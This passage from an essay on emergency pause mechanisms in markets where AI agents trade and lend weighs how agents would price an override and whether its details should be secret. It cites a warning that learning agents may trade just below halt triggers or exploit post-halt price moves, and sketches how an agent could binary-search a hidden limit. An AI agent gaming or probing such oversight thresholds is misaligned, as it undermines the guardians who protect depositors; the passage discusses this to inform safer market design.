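Tomašev and his co-authors argue that a system for interrupting agents must keep track of the tasks those agents have delegated, and must include a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted. That is feasible inside one market, but there may be no complete list of who is working for whom across several. Contracts could record which job each subcontract belongs to, so that an extension for Bob's agent also applied to its payment to Carol's agent, but Carol would then wait for her money because of a flaw in a market she had never used.

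Agents mostly do not make ordinary loans to each other yet. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform for agents, had payments and basic ratings but no lending or insurance. But an agent can already borrow from a protocol like Aave, where a pause exposes it to the same liquidation risk as any other borrower.

### Would agents put a price on the override?

A provider's agent could compare two markets that differ only in whether someone can pause them. Suppose a job pays $100, and a flaw has a 0.5% chance of emptying the contract before the agent gets paid. Without a pause, the expected loss is 50 cents. If a guardian saves 40% of the money by pausing the contract, as in the table, the expected loss falls to 30 cents.

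The pause can also cost the agent money by delaying payment. If there is a 2% chance of a five-day delay, and each day costs the agent 0.1% of the money, the expected cost is one cent. The agent should then be willing to work for about 19 cents less in the market with the guardian. But if a five-day delay would leave the agent unable to pay for its server, finish the job and collect the $100, the expected cost is $2. So agents with savings would prefer the market with a pause, while those without would avoid it or charge more.

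Like a human depositor, the agent can't find the 2% in the code. It would have to estimate that figure from past pauses, and a new market has none. If pauses had a maximum length, as Lido's emergency pause does, the agent could at least work out the longest delay a single pause could cause.

Reading the code may also reveal ways to profit from the override. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* warns that learning agents may trade just below the level that triggers a halt, or exploit predictable price movements after one. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes withholding details of the market's monitoring and oversight from its agents. But if the override is secret, depositors can't tell whether it can only limit withdrawals or can also confiscate their funds.

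The limit would also be hard to keep secret. Anyone can read a limit written into a public contract. Even if the limit were hidden, an agent that knew it was below $2.5 million could find it to within about $10,000 in eight attempts by halving the range each time. But any attempt above the limit would trigger the stop and draw attention to the agent's account.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish who can stop the market, what they can stop and when the stop must end, but keep secret some of the suspicious patterns that the guardian's monitoring software looks for. Depositors would then know the most that the guardian could do to them, without a thief knowing exactly what would prompt the guardian to act.
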